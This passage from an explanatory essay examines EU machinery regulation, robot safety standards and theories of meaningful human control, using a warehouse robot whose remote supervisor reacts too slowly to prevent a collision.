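The rules on autonomous mobile machines are more specific. CEN, a European standards organisation, lists the "supervisor" and "supervisory function" among the additions to the older directive. The supervisor must remotely receive information that gives an accurate view of the machine and warns of danger. They may start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, but only while they can see its working area directly or on a screen. The machine must not operate unless the supervisory function is active.

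These rules leave a remote supervisor little scope to take over a robot's hands in the way Li and colleagues tested. A manufacturer would probably have to offer this kind of control as a separate remote-control mode with its own safeguards. The supervision rules also set no maximum response time, so a supervisor could clearly see a collision coming and still be unable to prevent it.

A warehouse that adds a machine to an existing system can take on a manufacturer's legal responsibilities. According to HMS Networks, which makes industrial communication equipment, the warehouse operator has to analyse the risks again, and if it finds new or greater hazards for the whole system, it may legally become the manufacturer. A site engineer who links a robot to a conveyor could then be doing the work that the regulation expects of a manufacturer.

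It is less clear whether the regulation covers household robots. It excludes household appliances covered by the EU's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment. A humanoid sold to do housework might count as such an appliance, although it moves around the home and can be much stronger than a washing machine. The regulation also excludes machines built specially for temporary research use in laboratories, so the robots in many of the experiments described above wouldn't have to meet it.

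### Robot standards

Standards turn such general requirements into measurements engineers can check. They are voluntary, but a manufacturer that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised for this purpose is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

ISO 10218:2025 has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. It requires both an emergency stop and a protective stop, states the reliability requirements for safety functions more explicitly than earlier editions did, and covers cybersecurity where an attack could affect safety. It doesn't require a person to approve the robot's actions, and its limits on speed, force and distance apply whether a human programmed the motion or a neural network produced it. The standard is for industrial robots, not consumer products used at home.

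A separate standard, ISO 25785-1, is still a draft. It covers industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to remain stable. Cutting the power may make such a robot fall, a problem that Ding and colleagues encountered and that the standard has to address. Until ISO publishes it, manufacturers have to justify much of a humanoid's stopping behaviour through their own risk assessment. Even when finished, the standard will not cover humanoids in homes, because it applies only to industrial robots.

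### Who is in control when the supervisor is too slow

Suppose a warehouse robot is moving at 1.5 m/s and can brake at 3 m/s². A remote supervisor watches it on a screen and has a stop button, but the robot starts braking one second after a danger appears. A worker steps out from behind shelves and stands still one metre in front of the robot.

The robot hits the worker at full speed after 0.67 seconds, before the brakes come on. The supervisor could have prevented the collision only if the robot had been moving at 0.87 m/s or slower. An automatic stop with a 0.1-second delay would have stopped the robot after 53 centimetres.

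In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for human control that don't depend on someone pressing a button. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts around it. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for what happens.

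A warehouse could meet both conditions with limits set in advance. The scanner stops the robot because a person is in the way, which is the reason that should matter. A site engineer has measured the stopping distance, has the authority to lower the speed and accepts responsibility for the result. On this account, people have meaningful control over the robot even if nobody is watching when the worker steps out.

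Without the scanner, the same account gives the opposite result. The robot keeps moving whether or not anyone is in front of it, so its behaviour doesn't respond to the reason for stopping. The supervisor may understand the danger perfectly but still can't influence the collision.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over it. She compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Her cases include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447.

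If almost all of the one-second delay was human, the warehouse robot's log would record that the supervisor pressed the button a third of a second after the impact. Even a good response would have come too late at the speed someone had set for the robot weeks earlier, but an investigator who saw only the log might conclude that the supervisor was inattentive.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found that people often can't provide the oversight the policies expect. The policies may still make a flawed system look acceptable. Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, institutions should have to justify using it and show that any planned human oversight works.

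Green's evidence concerns officials who use algorithms to make decisions, not people who stop machines. The argument still applies to the warehouse, because managers might decide they don't need a scanner if someone is already watching. They could test that assumption by pushing a dummy in front of the robot at unexpected moments. With one metre of space and a one-second delay, the supervisor would fail to stop the robot in time in every trial.

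Despite their differences, all three positions give reasons to reject the version in which the stop button is the only protection. The Machinery Regulation would also rule it out, because an emergency stop can't replace other safeguards. It's less clear whether Article 14 would, if it applied. The warehouse has the stop button that the article mentions, but it would be hard to argue that the supervisor can "effectively" oversee a collision that ends before they can respond.

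The disagreement is harder to resolve when the limits don't cover a hazard. Suppose the scanner is 20 centimetres above the floor and the robot carries a long pipe that sticks out at chest height. The learned policy turns the robot unexpectedly, and the pipe hits someone the scanner didn't detect in time. The site engineer knew how quickly the robot could stop, but nobody had tested how the policy handled long loads. The tracing condition may then fail, even though somebody signed a risk assessment.

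Engineers can also end up in a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. If the developer of a robot's control policy tells a site engineer little about how the policy behaves, signing off on its limits may give the engineer no more control than a stop button gives a supervisor. Limits set in advance count as meaningful control only if the person responsible for them has test results, the authority to refuse the installation and enough time to exercise that authority.

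The supervisor can still prevent other accidents in the same warehouse. If the robot keeps nudging a stack of pallets and the stack slowly begins to lean, the supervisor has plenty of time to stop the robot, even with a one-second delay. They can also stop a robot that has picked up a leaking container, or call for help if it has trapped someone. The warehouse could state in writing, before the robot starts, that the supervisor is responsible for the leaning pallets and the site engineer for the blind corner. After a collision at that corner, investigators would start with the speed limit and the scanner rather than with how quickly the supervisor pressed the button.
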